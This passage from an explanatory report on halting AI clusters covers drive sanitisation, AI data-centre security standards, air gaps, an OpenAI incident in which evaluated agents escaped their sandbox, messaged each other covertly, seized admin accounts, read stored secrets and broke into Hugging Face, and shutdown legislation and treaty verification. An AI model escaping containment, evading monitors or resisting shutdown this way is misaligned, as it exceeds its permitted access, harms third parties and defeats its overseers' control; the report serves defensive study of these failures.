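| Purge | Uses the drive's dedicated erase commands, deletes its encryption keys, or demagnetises it | Advanced laboratory recovery | Often |
| Destroy | Melts, burns or disintegrates the drive | Advanced laboratory recovery | No |

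Clearing is a poor choice for the flash drives in AI servers because ordinary write commands can't reach the drives' spare areas. In the draft's example, the spare areas of an 800 GB drive come to 124 GB, or about 15% of that capacity. Repeating the overwrite doesn't help, and Chandramouli and Hibbard advise against the old practices of making up to 39 passes. They also advise against shredding or pulverising any but the least sensitive drives, because data is now stored so densely that small fragments can hold a lot of it.

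Cryptographic erase purges a self-encrypting drive by destroying its encryption key. The drive encrypts everything it stores and can't decrypt it without the key. Deleting the key takes a fraction of a second, whereas overwriting an 8-terabyte drive at 2 GB per second takes more than an hour. The encrypted data stays on the drive, so its safety depends on the strength of the encryption and on nobody having another copy of the key.

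The draft therefore attached conditions. The drive must have encrypted the data from the start, because turning on encryption later may leave older, readable data behind. Staff must know where the key is stored and delete every copy, including backups. The final version also clarifies when keys held outside the drive might be acceptable, according to NIST's announcement, *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (2025).

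Overwriting a drive removes the model weights stored on it, but not copies elsewhere. If a company encrypted all its checkpoints with one key, destroying that key would make them all unreadable, wherever they were stored. That could help someone trying to stop a model for good. But it wouldn't affect decrypted copies, such as those in the memory of a server running the model, and it would make the company's backups unusable. A company that only wants to pause a run should keep the key and restrict access to it.

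A failed drive is often the hardest to erase because it may not accept commands, and destruction may be the only option. Under the draft, a drive still counts as under the organisation's control if a maintenance company has agreed by contract to protect the data, but not if it goes back under warranty and won't return. Operators should negotiate the right to keep failed drives, since a new drive costs almost nothing compared with a leading model.

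After erasing a drive, staff have to verify that the operation finished and then validate that it was suitable for the drive and worked. For example, a demagnetising machine can complete its cycle on a flash drive and report success without touching the data. Under the draft, the tool's completion status is generally enough, and staff need to read samples back from the drive only if their organisation requires it. The draft acknowledges that this relies heavily on the manufacturer having built the erase command correctly. I would be reluctant to skip the sampling for drives that held weights.

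 A sample read is a small extra cost next to the value of the data.

The draft also recommends a certificate for each sanitised drive, recording its serial number, the method and tool used, where the drive is going, and the name and signature of whoever checked it. If a cluster had 20,000 servers with eight drives each, and 1% of the drives failed every year, staff would fill in 1,600 certificates a year, or more than four a day. Scanning barcodes makes this manageable.

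Erasure certificates cover only the drives that reached the person erasing them. To find a drive that went missing before erasure, staff need a record of every drive that entered the site, which they can compare with the drives in service, in storage and on certificates.

### What the 2026 documents add for AI data centres

NIST released Guo and Tomlinson's paper in July 2026 as a draft of SP 800-239 and took comments until 25 September. It divides an AI data centre into four zones:

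- The computing zone contains the servers and GPUs that train and run models.
- The data storage zone holds training data, checkpoints and finished models.
- The access zone connects users and outside data sources to the site.
- The management zone contains the scheduler, monitoring and administrators' tools.

Management controllers sit on servers in the computing and storage zones but connect to the management zone through a separate network. Guo and Tomlinson note that the controllers can change startup settings, install firmware and control how a server boots. A technician who needs access to one faulty controller should therefore not get access to the whole management network, because she could then reach thousands of other controllers.

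The draft describes hardware failures as daily and sometimes hourly events, but it has no section on maintenance. It also leaves the building, power, cooling, supply chain and staff to a separate project. This division is reasonable, but every repair falls under both projects, because someone from the supply chain enters the building and opens a server. Until NIST finishes the separate project, operators have to combine the draft with the maintenance controls in SP 800-53 themselves.

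Others had already pointed out the lack of a dedicated standard. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a report by the think tank IAPS that drew on 21 experts, called for one and warned that weights could leave through management networks as well as the main ones. *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), by another think tank, the Foundation for American Innovation, compared widely used security standards with the needs of a data centre that trains models for a single owner. It found that many existing controls still applied, but that the standards were not designed for AI training.

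Several of the gaps the analysis identified affect maintenance. Existing standards don't adequately protect checkpoints. A compromised management network can cause problems across a whole cluster. Buyers have little leverage over firmware because few companies sell the hardware. The analysis recommends treating checkpoint storage as a highly privileged system and the management network as "Tier-0", the most sensitive level.

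It also recommends starting from NIST's baseline for high-impact systems. The security overlay for high-performance computing that NIST (2026) published in May adapts 60 controls and builds on the moderate baseline instead, and Guo and Tomlinson intend to draw on that work. The choice of baseline can matter a lot. In one FedRAMP class, for example, an uncleared technician needs only an escort, while the next class up also requires someone to remove the drives. The higher baseline seems better suited to machines that hold leading models, though it would make frequent repairs slower.

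### What an air gap does and doesn't do

An air gap is the absence of any network connection between a system and the outside. It blocks one kind of route, the network, very well. Guo and Tomlinson mention air gaps only briefly, as something data centres sometimes need to keep training data untainted and legally compliant.

| Route or risk | Effect of an air gap |
|---|---|
| Remote sessions from outside | Stops them, if it covers the management network too |
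| Sending weights out over a network | Stops it |
| Software and firmware updates | Staff still have to carry them in |
| Diagnostic laptops and removable media | No effect |
| Replacement parts | No effect |
| Failed drives leaving the site | No effect |
| A job already running inside | It continues, unless it needs something from outside |
| Copies made earlier | No effect |

Cutting the connection completely is expensive, because AI data centres often bring in outside data and serve outside users. Guo and Tomlinson suggest limiting the speed of the gateways at some high-security sites. An 800 GB model would take about 18 hours to transfer out at 100 megabits per second, and about 74 days at 1 megabit per second. The limit gives staff time to notice a transfer, but it has no effect on a drive returned under warranty, which could hold the same 800 GB.

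An isolated site still needs security fixes and new firmware, which somebody has to bring in on a drive or laptop, so the tool and media checks in MA-3 matter more there than at a connected site. The checks before return to service matter just as much, because replacement parts arrive with firmware already installed.

To verify an air gap, staff have to trace every cable that leaves the site, including those for management controllers, remote storage, the building's cooling controls and other training sites, and look for wireless equipment. A failed attempt to reach the internet from one server shows only that one route is closed.

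The gap also prevents anyone from stopping the system remotely, just as the network failure in Facebook's 2021 outage blocked remote access, so the company needs trained staff on site at all hours.

Copies that left the cluster before it was disconnected are the hardest to deal with. Disconnecting the cluster today does not affect a checkpoint that somebody backed up to another site last week. Staff can find such copies only by searching storage records, transfer logs and the machines themselves, as in OpenAI's July 2026 incident, where software had already spread.

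## OpenAI's July 2026 incident: stopping software that had spread

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating escaped the environment meant to contain them and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An agent is a model connected to tools, so it can run code and take many steps on its own. To end the incident, OpenAI had to stop the agents, close the accounts they had opened, remove what they had left on other machines, and find every copy of the model behind most of the activity, which took ten days, from 19 to 29 July. An earlier attempt to stop the agents from misusing OpenAI's own systems had failed at the start of the month.

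Most of the dates and times come from a technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August. The report is OpenAI's account of its own failure, but it is detailed and includes decisions that reflect badly on the company. OpenAI brought in the security company CrowdStrike to validate key findings, and two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, reviewed the models' behaviour.

### A stop that lasted two days

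On 27 June, a security tool alerted OpenAI to unusual scanning inside its research network. Responders traced it to ExploitGym, an evaluation that tests whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. They also found that the agents were leaving each other messages and reaching other parts of the network through a shared internal service meant to supply software packages. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

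An evaluation of hacking ability is supposed to produce activity that looks like an attack, which may have made this alert easier to dismiss. But the agents were meant to attack only the test's targets, not OpenAI's own network, and stopping a test costs much less than stopping a large training run.

The agents carried on for another week. Late on 4 July, their heavy use of the shared service made it unavailable, and the next day responders found that the agents had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI took the service offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials (the passwords and digital keys that gave them access). A rebuilt version came online early on 6 July, and cybersecurity evaluations resumed on 7 July. At 00:06 UTC on 8 July, agents reached the public internet again.

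According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal team had noticed the message board and some forbidden internet access in late May, and the responders to the June alert had also seen the message board. But the leaders handling the July outage did not know it existed. As on Piper Alpha, the people who restarted the equipment lacked information that their colleagues could have given them.

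### What a check before the restart would have had to cover

OpenAI closed the route that responders had found by removing a shared password from new workloads, blocking the vulnerable parts of the service and restricting the requests that agents could send it. On 6 July, three attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt service failed, which would have looked like good evidence that the repairs had worked. The agents then got out through a different flaw that nobody had known about.

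| Question to settle before restarting | Position on 7 July |
|---|---|
| Is the old route closed? | Apparently yes |
| Is there another way out through the same service? | Yes, and agents used it the next day |
| Can agents on separate tasks still leave each other messages? | Yes, by a new method |
| Has the model's behaviour changed? | No sign that it had |
| Does the evaluation still push agents to look for a way out? | Yes |
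| Would anyone notice quickly if it happened again? | No |
| Do the people approving the restart know about earlier warnings? | Not all of them |

Testing only the old route can miss other routes, just as pressing a server's front button after a lockout doesn't show whether its management controller can still turn it on. However, a checklist can't include a flaw nobody knows about. OpenAI could have removed the shared service altogether, as it did on 20 July, so that its flaws no longer mattered. Or it could have had models of similar ability search for a way out before restarting, as it did in September.

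The question about the model's behaviour has no equivalent in ordinary maintenance. Rebuilding the package service wiped the agents' message board, but the research model behind most of the activity had trained during the weeks when the board existed. OpenAI later found that training had rewarded some improvised communication between agents, which probably made the model more likely to try it again. The rebuild did not change the model's weights, which stored what it had learned.

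The evaluation had not changed much either. Its 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Removing them, or limiting how long agents could work on them, would have relieved much of the pressure to look for answers elsewhere.

Better monitoring would also have helped. OpenAI had software that read models' written reasoning for signs of misconduct, but did not run it on these evaluations. The company estimates that the current version would have alerted staff more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. The estimate may be optimistic, because OpenAI used what it learned from the incident to improve its monitoring methods.

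OpenAI had some experience checking a model before restoring access. Earlier in 2026 it had paused employees' use of a model built for long tasks after the model bypassed restrictions. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how staff then recreated a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved and ran it again with new safeguards. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misconduct, and staff judged everything the safeguards missed to be low severity.

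Such a replay is a reasonable minimum, since a safeguard that fails on a known case is unlikely to work on a new one. But the model may not repeat the same actions, and the replayed situations cover only failures that staff have already noticed. A replay on 7 July would probably have confirmed that the old route was closed without revealing the new one.

### The shutdown, from 19 to 29 July

Responders went after the evaluation first and the model later.

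| Date (times in UTC) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 19 July, 12:03 | A security tool raises an alert about unusual account activity |
| 19 July, 17:37 | Responders begin stopping active ExploitGym runs |
| 20 July, first hours | Responders end six workloads that the models had created, disable 311 repositories used for messages, and remove 22 administrator accounts |
| 20 July, later measures | OpenAI blocks ExploitGym from starting at all and initially denies all outbound network access to workloads in the research environment |
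| 23 July | By this date, staff have reported all workloads of the research model's family shut down, and OpenAI has locked down the weights |
| 25 July | OpenAI stops all training and use of the model, and of models derived from it |
| 29 July | Staff identify another checkpoint from the family and shut it down |

The first stop came five and a half hours after the alert. In that time, agents read 956 stored secrets and gained full control of a machine underneath their container, the software enclosure they were running in. OpenAI did not yet know that the alert was connected to Hugging Face, which had announced a security incident on 16 July without knowing who was responsible.

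Stopping a run does not delete the accounts it created. At 16:48 on 19 July, an agent created an administrator account on the shared service. Responders began stopping the runs 49 minutes later, but did not delete the account until 00:55 the next morning. Another agent with the right credentials could have logged in to the account for more than seven hours after the first runs stopped.

Blocking new launches mattered as much as ending the active runs, because a researcher or an automatic system working through a list of evaluations could otherwise have started ExploitGym again on other machines. OpenAI made the evaluation fail on launch and removed it from the index. These steps resemble draining a server, which blocks all new work on that machine, but they blocked only this evaluation and did so on every machine.

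The responders had also preserved files that agents had stored in an account at an outside storage company, which OpenAI calls Organization 1. These files included login credentials for Hugging Face. When OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, it learned that the company had already replaced two of the credentials during its own investigation, which suggested that both companies were investigating the same incident. If responders had wiped everything the agents had touched, this connection might have taken much longer to find.

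OpenAI also had to decide which software to stop. The research model carried out most of the intrusion, but agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model, took part with reduced safeguards. On 19 July, agents running a third model, also internal, broke into OpenAI's systems. Stopping ExploitGym halted the evaluation for every model running it, while the later measures applied to all uses of the research model.

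GPT-5.6 Sol stayed available to customers throughout. OpenAI justifies this by saying that the commercial version runs with protections that were switched off for the evaluation. In its tests after the incident, the safeguards and instructions used in its products could reduce attempts to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold. That is a good reason to treat the two versions differently, although the figure is OpenAI's own and a lower rate of attempts does not rule them out.

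### The checkpoint that turned up six days later

According to OpenAI's report, all workloads involving the model's family "were reported shut down" by 23 July. Six days later, staff found another checkpoint from the same family and shut it down. OpenAI describes it as "low-traffic", which suggests it was still in occasional use. The report does not link the checkpoint to any harm.

A report that everything is off covers only the things somebody checked. The Daejeon crew believed the power was off because they had counted the UPS but forgotten seven battery racks. In OpenAI's case, the teams responsible for the known workloads could each have truthfully confirmed that theirs had stopped while the forgotten checkpoint kept running.

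The entry for 25 July raises a similar doubt. If every workload in the family had stopped by 23 July, no training or use of the model should have been left to stop two days later. Perhaps the first measure covered running jobs and the second was a general ban, or perhaps the earlier report was incomplete in other ways. OpenAI does not explain the difference.

Staff could easily lose track of a checkpoint. If a training run like Llama 3's saved every 19 minutes for 54 days, it would write about 4,100 checkpoints. Staff would delete most of them, but researchers might copy a few to test an idea, train a new variant from one, or leave one running on a small group of machines for colleagues to try. A search for busy machines would find the heavily used copies first, might miss a copy left running for colleagues, and would not find copies sitting unused in storage.

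A better inventory would be a register that staff keep up to date before anything goes wrong, with an entry for each checkpoint that records:

- which run produced it, and which later models started from it
- every place where a copy is stored
- every machine or service that has loaded it
- who may use it, and which keys decrypt it.

Staff could then check the register against storage logs, the scheduler's job list and the weights loaded on running machines. Each check can miss copies that another would find. Storage logs can reveal an idle copy, while inspecting running machines can catch a model that somebody loaded before a central copy was deleted. If a checkpoint appeared in the logs but not in the register, the register would be incomplete and staff should keep searching.

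Keeping such a register burdens researchers, who constantly create and discard checkpoints. It could be mostly automatic if the storage system blocked saving or loading weights without an entry. The plan of action in OpenAI's August report includes tools for halting evaluations across the company but does not mention a register of checkpoints. The report also does not mention an outside check that the 29 July checkpoint was the last.

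To OpenAI's credit, it kept searching after reporting that the workloads had been shut down. Many organisations would have ended the search on 23 July.

### What cutting the power would have left behind

Cutting the power to the affected cluster as soon as the alert came in on 19 July would have stopped the agents there before they read the 956 secrets. OpenAI was running the cluster on a managed cloud service, so another company probably owned the breakers, but the cloud provider could have switched the machines off. This would have been a useful emergency measure, though four kinds of leftovers would have survived it.

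| What would have survived | Why it matters | What OpenAI did about it |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoints stored elsewhere | Staff or software could load the model on other machines | Moved the family's checkpoints to restricted storage, removed available copies from their original locations and began rekeying them |
| Valid credentials | They work from any machine that can reach the service | Removed the 22 administrator accounts and contacted Hugging Face about replacing its credentials |
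| Outside accounts | They are on other companies' machines | Preserved the agents' files at Organization 1, then began removing the public ones |
| Files left on shared services | Other agents can find and use them | Disabled the 311 repositories, then removed the package service from the research environment |

Files on shared services are the least obvious danger, but they had already caused trouble. On 19 July, agents running the third model found signing keys that earlier agents had left on the package service, and used them to become administrators again. The new agents used a different model from the earlier ones, and the earlier agents' runs did not need to be active.

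Deleting accounts was also not enough, because anyone who held the signing keys could create new administrator credentials. Responders had to replace the keys or remove the service that accepted them. Similarly, a copied password stays valid until someone changes it, even if responders end the session of the agent that used it.

OpenAI could not by itself stop everything on outside systems. Agents had run programs on Hugging Face's servers and in a customer's application at Modal, a cloud computing company. Only those who controlled these systems could end the programs or revoke access, so OpenAI needed to know which organisations to contact. By late October it had informed more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). That figure comes from a wider review of the activity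 of OpenAI's models, so most of those organisations may have been unconnected to the Hugging Face incident.

Moving and rekeying the checkpoints also has limits. Rekeying usually means re-encrypting data under a new key so that the old key no longer opens it. Like destroying a key, this leaves any decrypted copies elsewhere readable. OpenAI sensibly referred to "available copies", because staff can remove only the copies they know about and can reach.

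### The 30-minute rule

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) set out a new rule for the company's most serious alerts. OpenAI's monitors now check models' internal activity as the models produce each piece of text, and pass anything suspicious to more thorough automated investigators. If these find a likely violation of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. The teams are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm.

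The new rule shifts the need for proof from stopping an activity to letting it continue. On 27 June, staff confirmed that agents were misusing the shared service but let the run continue because they saw no need to stop it. Under the new rule, confirming the activity would be a reason to pause it if the alert was in the most serious category. Similarly, the US electrical rule requires workers to assume that a conductor is live if nobody has locked it out.

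OpenAI also aims to issue each alert within 30 minutes after its monitors flag concerning activity, so nearly an hour could pass before the pause. In July, agents took less than 13 hours to get from a single Hugging Face server process to administrator-level access across several clusters. An hour's delay would have been tolerable at that speed but could be too long for faster agents.

If the rule had applied to the alert on 19 July, responders would have had to pause activity by 12:33, about two hours before agents read the stored secrets. But an ordinary security tool raised that alert, and responders only later connected it with ExploitGym, so they would first have had to work out which activity to pause, or else stop the whole research environment. OpenAI is developing tools to halt work by the type of job, agent or evaluation, which should make this choice easier.

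At the $2 per GPU-hour assumed earlier, a false alarm that idled 16,384 GPUs for an hour would cost about $33,000, much less than the damage from a real intrusion. A greater danger is that staff who get frequent false alarms will learn to dismiss alerts quickly. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the model use it covers.

The rule depends on someone answering the page. OpenAI is working on a system that would end an evaluation automatically if nobody responds within a short time, and its stated goal is "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues". Some automation seems unavoidable, because agents can work overnight and act much faster than a person can read their logs. Pausing an evaluation automatically is also fairly low-risk, because staff can restart it. Automatically deleting accounts or files would be riskier, since a mistake could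 destroy evidence or interrupt unrelated work.

An automatic shutdown must be out of the agents' reach. The secrets that agents read on 19 July included credentials for sensors in OpenAI's security monitoring tool. The Straits Times reports that METR and Redwood Research, in a pilot review earlier in 2026, found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the reviewers it had patched all the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this. Red Hat's rule that a fencing device must not rely on the suspect server also applies here. In artificial tests, some models have interfered with attempts to shut them down, so the shutdown should not need the model's cooperation.

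A pause under the rule is also only the first step in a shutdown. Staff still have to revoke credentials, look for leftover files and decide who can approve a restart. OpenAI has promised clearer rules on who may stop a run and who may restart one.

### OpenAI's other pauses in 2026

The July incident led to several wider pauses. Unlike the lockdown of the research model, these were temporary, and OpenAI kept the checkpoints so that training could resume. Some affected reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for success.

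| When | What OpenAI paused | What it did before restarting |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier in 2026 | Employees' use of the model built for long tasks | Replayed past failures with new safeguards |
| Immediately after the July incident | Use of its most advanced models in research clusters, where they could run code or use internet tools | Reviewed each workload separately |
| Two weeks, announced on 18 August | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Strengthened and attacked its research environments, and expanded monitoring |
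| About 20 September to 1 October | Reinforcement learning and internal use of its most advanced models | Had agents try to escape, then repaired what they found |

Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, described the pause announced in August as covering "some aspects" of training. Smaller runs and evaluations continued, while the company's largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold. OpenAI also had a second reason to slow down. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out critical hacking ability in Astra, a model it was preparing to release. It halted some internal work on Astra, while lawmakers stepped up efforts to introduce an "AI Kill Switch" bill, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (Office of Rep. Lieu, 2026).

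Accounts of the September pause differ on when it began and why. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reported that the decision came on 25 September, hours after OpenAI disclosed that it was reviewing incidents in which agents had exceeded their instructions on federal websites. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* quotes OpenAI as saying that work resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, which puts the start at about 20 September. It also gives a different cause, that a research model had exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The most likely explanation is that OpenAI stopped some work several days before it announced the pause.

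The check before this restart was much more demanding than the one in early July. OpenAI had teams of agents attack its research environment. The agents found ways to escape their sandboxes (the isolated virtual computers where agents work), move between systems and reach the live internet. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports that they also found a way to exchange messages through shared processor hardware, which a search for open network connections would have missed. Fixing only the original configuration error before restarting would have left these routes open.

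After the repairs, OpenAI claimed its testing had not found an internet route that agents could "trivially exploit while concealing their activity from our monitors". This does not rule out a route that takes real effort to exploit, or one that agents could use only with their activity visible to the monitors, so containment still depends partly on the monitors and the people who answer their alerts.

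OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October, explains that the company's most advanced models now train with stored copies of web pages instead of live internet access. This resembles an air gap around the agents' work and closes the kind of exit they used in July. Responders would also have fewer outside accounts and files to track down after another failure, but the change does not affect checkpoints that staff copy between the company's own systems.

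As of 18 November, OpenAI was still holding back GPT-6.1 Astra, a newer model, to allow more time to meet its safety standards. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) cites this delay as an example of slowing releases, and says the Hugging Face incident showed why the company should not rely on sandboxing alone. OpenAI now monitors all internal use of its most advanced models with tools. It also requires a safety review before a model moves from research to employee use, and another before it reaches customers.

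## Proving to a government or treaty partner that a cluster is off

By 23 July 2026, OpenAI's staff had reported that all workloads of the misbehaving model's family were shut down, but six days later they found another checkpoint. An outsider would have had to take the company's word for both. Also on 23 July, two members of Congress introduced a bill that would let the US government order a shutdown and require it to check that the shutdown worked.

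A company that switches off its own cluster has to guard against mistakes, but a government or treaty partner also has to consider that the company may be lying. A dashboard, a management controller's reply or a signed permit is much weaker evidence when the company being checked controls it.

### What the AI Kill Switch Act would require

Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the bill as H.R. 9917. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), in the version that Lieu posted, the Secretary of Homeland Security would have 90 days after enactment to write rules for the largest AI companies. Each company would have to keep the technical ability to:

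- stop a model's inference, which means running the finished model
- end users' access to it
- suspend particular accounts, users or patterns of use that pose a risk
- shut the system down.

The Secretary would also have to consider milder measures, such as slowing a model, disabling one of its capabilities or moving its users to an earlier version. These matter when a sudden stop could disrupt critical infrastructure.

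A company would have 15 days to report a serious incident after learning of it. If the Secretary determined that one had occurred, an emergency order could follow.

| Step | Who acts | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, then issue the order | Secretary | None |
| Preserve the model's weights and telemetry (automatic records of its operation), and notify operators and users | Company | "As soon as practicable" |
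| Confirm that it has carried out the order | Company | "As soon as practicable" |
| Verify this through "audit, telemetry, on-site inspection, or other forensic review" | Secretary | None |
| Ask for reconsideration, while the order stays in force | Company | 48 hours |
| Answer that request; silence counts as a refusal | Secretary | Five days |
| Ask a federal appeals court to review the order | Company | 60 days |

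The bill sensibly treats the company's confirmation and the government's verification as separate duties. But the word "or" lets the government rely on telemetry alone, which normally comes from the company's own systems. If staff forgot a checkpoint, their telemetry might omit it too. An on-site inspection could establish that the known machines were off, and an audit of storage logs might find the forgotten checkpoint, so the government would do well to use both.

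Preserving the weights keeps evidence for investigators and lets the company restart the model if the order was a mistake, but it also leaves a copy that someone could run. OpenAI locked away its research model's checkpoints, but the bill doesn't require companies to lock away the weights they preserve.

The capabilities on the list mostly concern finished models. "Shut down" might include halting a training run, but the bill doesn't define the term or mention training.

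After notice and an opportunity for a hearing, violators could face penalties of up to $2 million a day, or up to $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions. The higher penalty would ruin a company that earned $500 million a year from its models, or about $1.4 million a day, but one that earned $50 billion a year, or about $137 million a day, might be tempted to pay it.

### Which models and incidents the bill covers

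A covered system is one developed using more than $100 million worth of computing at US cloud prices. A covered company operates such a system, offers it to third parties and, with its affiliates, earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year.

Rep. Ted Lieu's AI kill switch bill might require a company that is covered because of one popular product to be able to shut down all its expensive models, including unreleased ones. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) describes covered systems as those offered to third parties, which would seem to exempt models a company uses only internally, but that condition appears only in the bill's definition of a company.

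The wording slightly favors the exemption, but that reading would also exempt newly released models, which earned nothing the year before and are the ones the sponsors worry about most. The Department of Homeland Security could settle the matter, since the bill requires it to update both definitions by rule within 90 days and every year after that.

The exclusion for testing is harder to fix. A covered incident can be any of four things:

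- sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut down
- unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or does at least $100 million of damage
- a system hiding its capabilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- a loss of control, in which a system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

Each counts only if it happens "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find its flaws. The department's power to update definitions doesn't cover this definition, so Congress would have to change it.

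| Situation | Would the bill cover it? |
|---|---|
| An established commercial model resists shutdown in ordinary use | Yes |
| An internal-only model does the same during ordinary research | Perhaps, if the company qualifies through another product |
| A model misbehaves inside a test | No |
| A model escapes from a test and attacks another company | Disputable |

OpenAI's July incident belongs in the last row. The government could argue that testing ended when the agents left the test environment, because the bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment. OpenAI could reply that the evaluation was still running, and that the bill doesn't limit "other structured testing" to controlled environments. It could add that the agents were still trying to solve the evaluation, which was the goal it had set them.

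Some exclusion is necessary, because testers provoke bad behaviour on purpose and shouldn't have to report each success to the government. If the exclusion covered only conduct that stays inside the test environment, testers would still be spared those reports, and the law would apply to escapes.

Lieu's office overstates what the bill does when it claims, in *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), that the bill addresses the problems the Hugging Face incident caused, because the testing exclusion might cover that incident. The drafters could hardly have had the incident in mind, since the posted draft is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion (Virtualization & Cloud Review, *Just Before Hugging Face Breach, 'AI Kill Switch' Bill Was Introduced*).

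### The arguments over the bill, and its status

The sponsors mainly argue that no law requires developers of powerful models to be able to stop them. Lieu's office adds that the government's existing powers are poorly suited to shutting down models. It says the Department of Commerce had to use an export law to shut down two models from the AI company Anthropic because of their hacking abilities. Mark Beall, president of the AI Policy Network, which supports the bill, compares shutdown tools to a car's brakes and expects companies that have them to deploy products faster.

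Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) sets out objections to the bill. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, considers it "very unlikely" that the government could use such a law quickly enough to stop a cyber intrusion. He also fears that it would create "a sort of false baseline of safety", with companies meeting the legal minimum instead of competing to be safer, and that officials would misuse the power. Reason compares the bill to American drone rules, which it blames for holding back the commercial drone industry. It also reports concerns that the bill is a knee-jerk reaction to one incident, though the date on the draft suggests otherwise.

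Thierer is probably right that a government order would come too slowly. OpenAI's agents spread through several of Hugging Face's clusters in under 13 hours, and the Secretary would need to learn of an incident, consult two other officials and issue an order. But requiring companies to keep a working shutdown capability would help even if the government never issued an order, because a company could use that capability at once. People can't add a cut-off during an emergency, as the lack of one at Strasbourg showed. Thierer's worry about a false baseline is stronger, since a company could demonstrate once a year that it can shut off its public service and never look for stray checkpoints.

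As of 26 November 2026, the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the session ends. If it doesn't pass by then, he will have to reintroduce it in January, when he joins the leadership of a Democratic House. Other members have introduced a broader bill, the FRONTIER Act, which covers transparency, audits and incident reporting.

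### Physical evidence for a treaty partner

The US government could subpoena an American company's records and send inspectors to its buildings. A foreign government would have only the access that a treaty gave it, and the state it was checking might have the money and skill to cheat.

Showing that a cluster is off is easier than showing that it is running only permitted work, because inspectors don't need to know anything about the software. For this reason, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, requires chips to be powered off if verification methods can't give enough assurance that they are not doing prohibited work. Inspectors or other approved methods must then continually verify that the chips stay off.

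The most direct method is for inspectors to watch staff open the breakers and unplug the racks. Inspectors can then put a seal on each breaker and plug. A good seal lets them see if somebody has tampered with the connection, though neither a seal nor a padlock can stop a government from restarting machines on its own territory, since its staff can cut either one. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) cites as a precedent the tamper-evident seals that the International Atomic Energy Agency uses on nuclear material.

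Somebody could also unplug a rack in front of inspectors and later move its GPUs to another building. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, propose that inspectors count the chips at each site and install cameras, mainly to make sure that declared chips stay where they are.

| Method | What it can show | Whom or what the verifier must trust |
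|---|---|---|
| Witnessed unplugging, with seals | The machines lost power, and nobody has reconnected them through a sealed point | The inspectors and the seals |
| Cameras | Nobody has reconnected or removed the racks in view | The cameras, their recordings and their placement |
| Repeat inspections | The same chips are present and off at each visit | The inspectors, and the host's promise to open every room |
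| Power meters | How much electricity passes a given point | The meters, and a complete plan of the wiring |
| Thermal sensors | Whether equipment is giving off heat, whatever powers it | The sensors, and a complete plan of the cooling |
| On-chip mechanisms | What a chip has done, or that it has no permission to run | The chip's designer, manufacturer and firmware |
| Network taps | What data the chips exchange | The makers of the taps, and experts from both sides who vet them |
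| Whistleblowers and interviews | Violations anywhere, including at secret sites | Insiders' willingness to talk |

Thermal sensors complement power meters because nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat. A rack running on a hidden battery would not show up on the grid meter, but it would still warm its coolant.

On-chip mechanisms are less suited to confirming that a cluster is off, because a chip without power can't send any signal. They could be more useful for preventing a restart. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes "offline licensing", in which a chip works only while it holds a valid cryptographic licence. An authority could halt a cluster by not renewing its licences. But the party that wants to evade the control still has the chip, and the paper lists protection against physical tampering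 by states as an open problem.

*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) rates technological readiness as high for regular inspections and continuous monitoring of data centres, and low for monitoring through hardware mechanisms. These ratings are the paper's own preliminary estimates, but they seem reasonable, since inspectors have counted weapons and sealed containers for decades.

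In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) recommend several independent layers of verification, so that a failure in one doesn't defeat the whole system. They expect states to be able to get round on-chip features, network taps and sensors until research advances. Whistleblower programmes are closer to ready, but how well they work depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. Covertly restarting one rack might involve only a few loyal technicians, far fewer people than a secret training run on thousands of chips would need.

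Even perfect evidence from one site doesn't show whether other sites are off. Baker and colleagues treat the search for hidden data centres as a separate task, and Barnett and colleagues consider it unclear whether anyone could shut down a system that had spread widely across personal computers.

### Detecting training with a power meter

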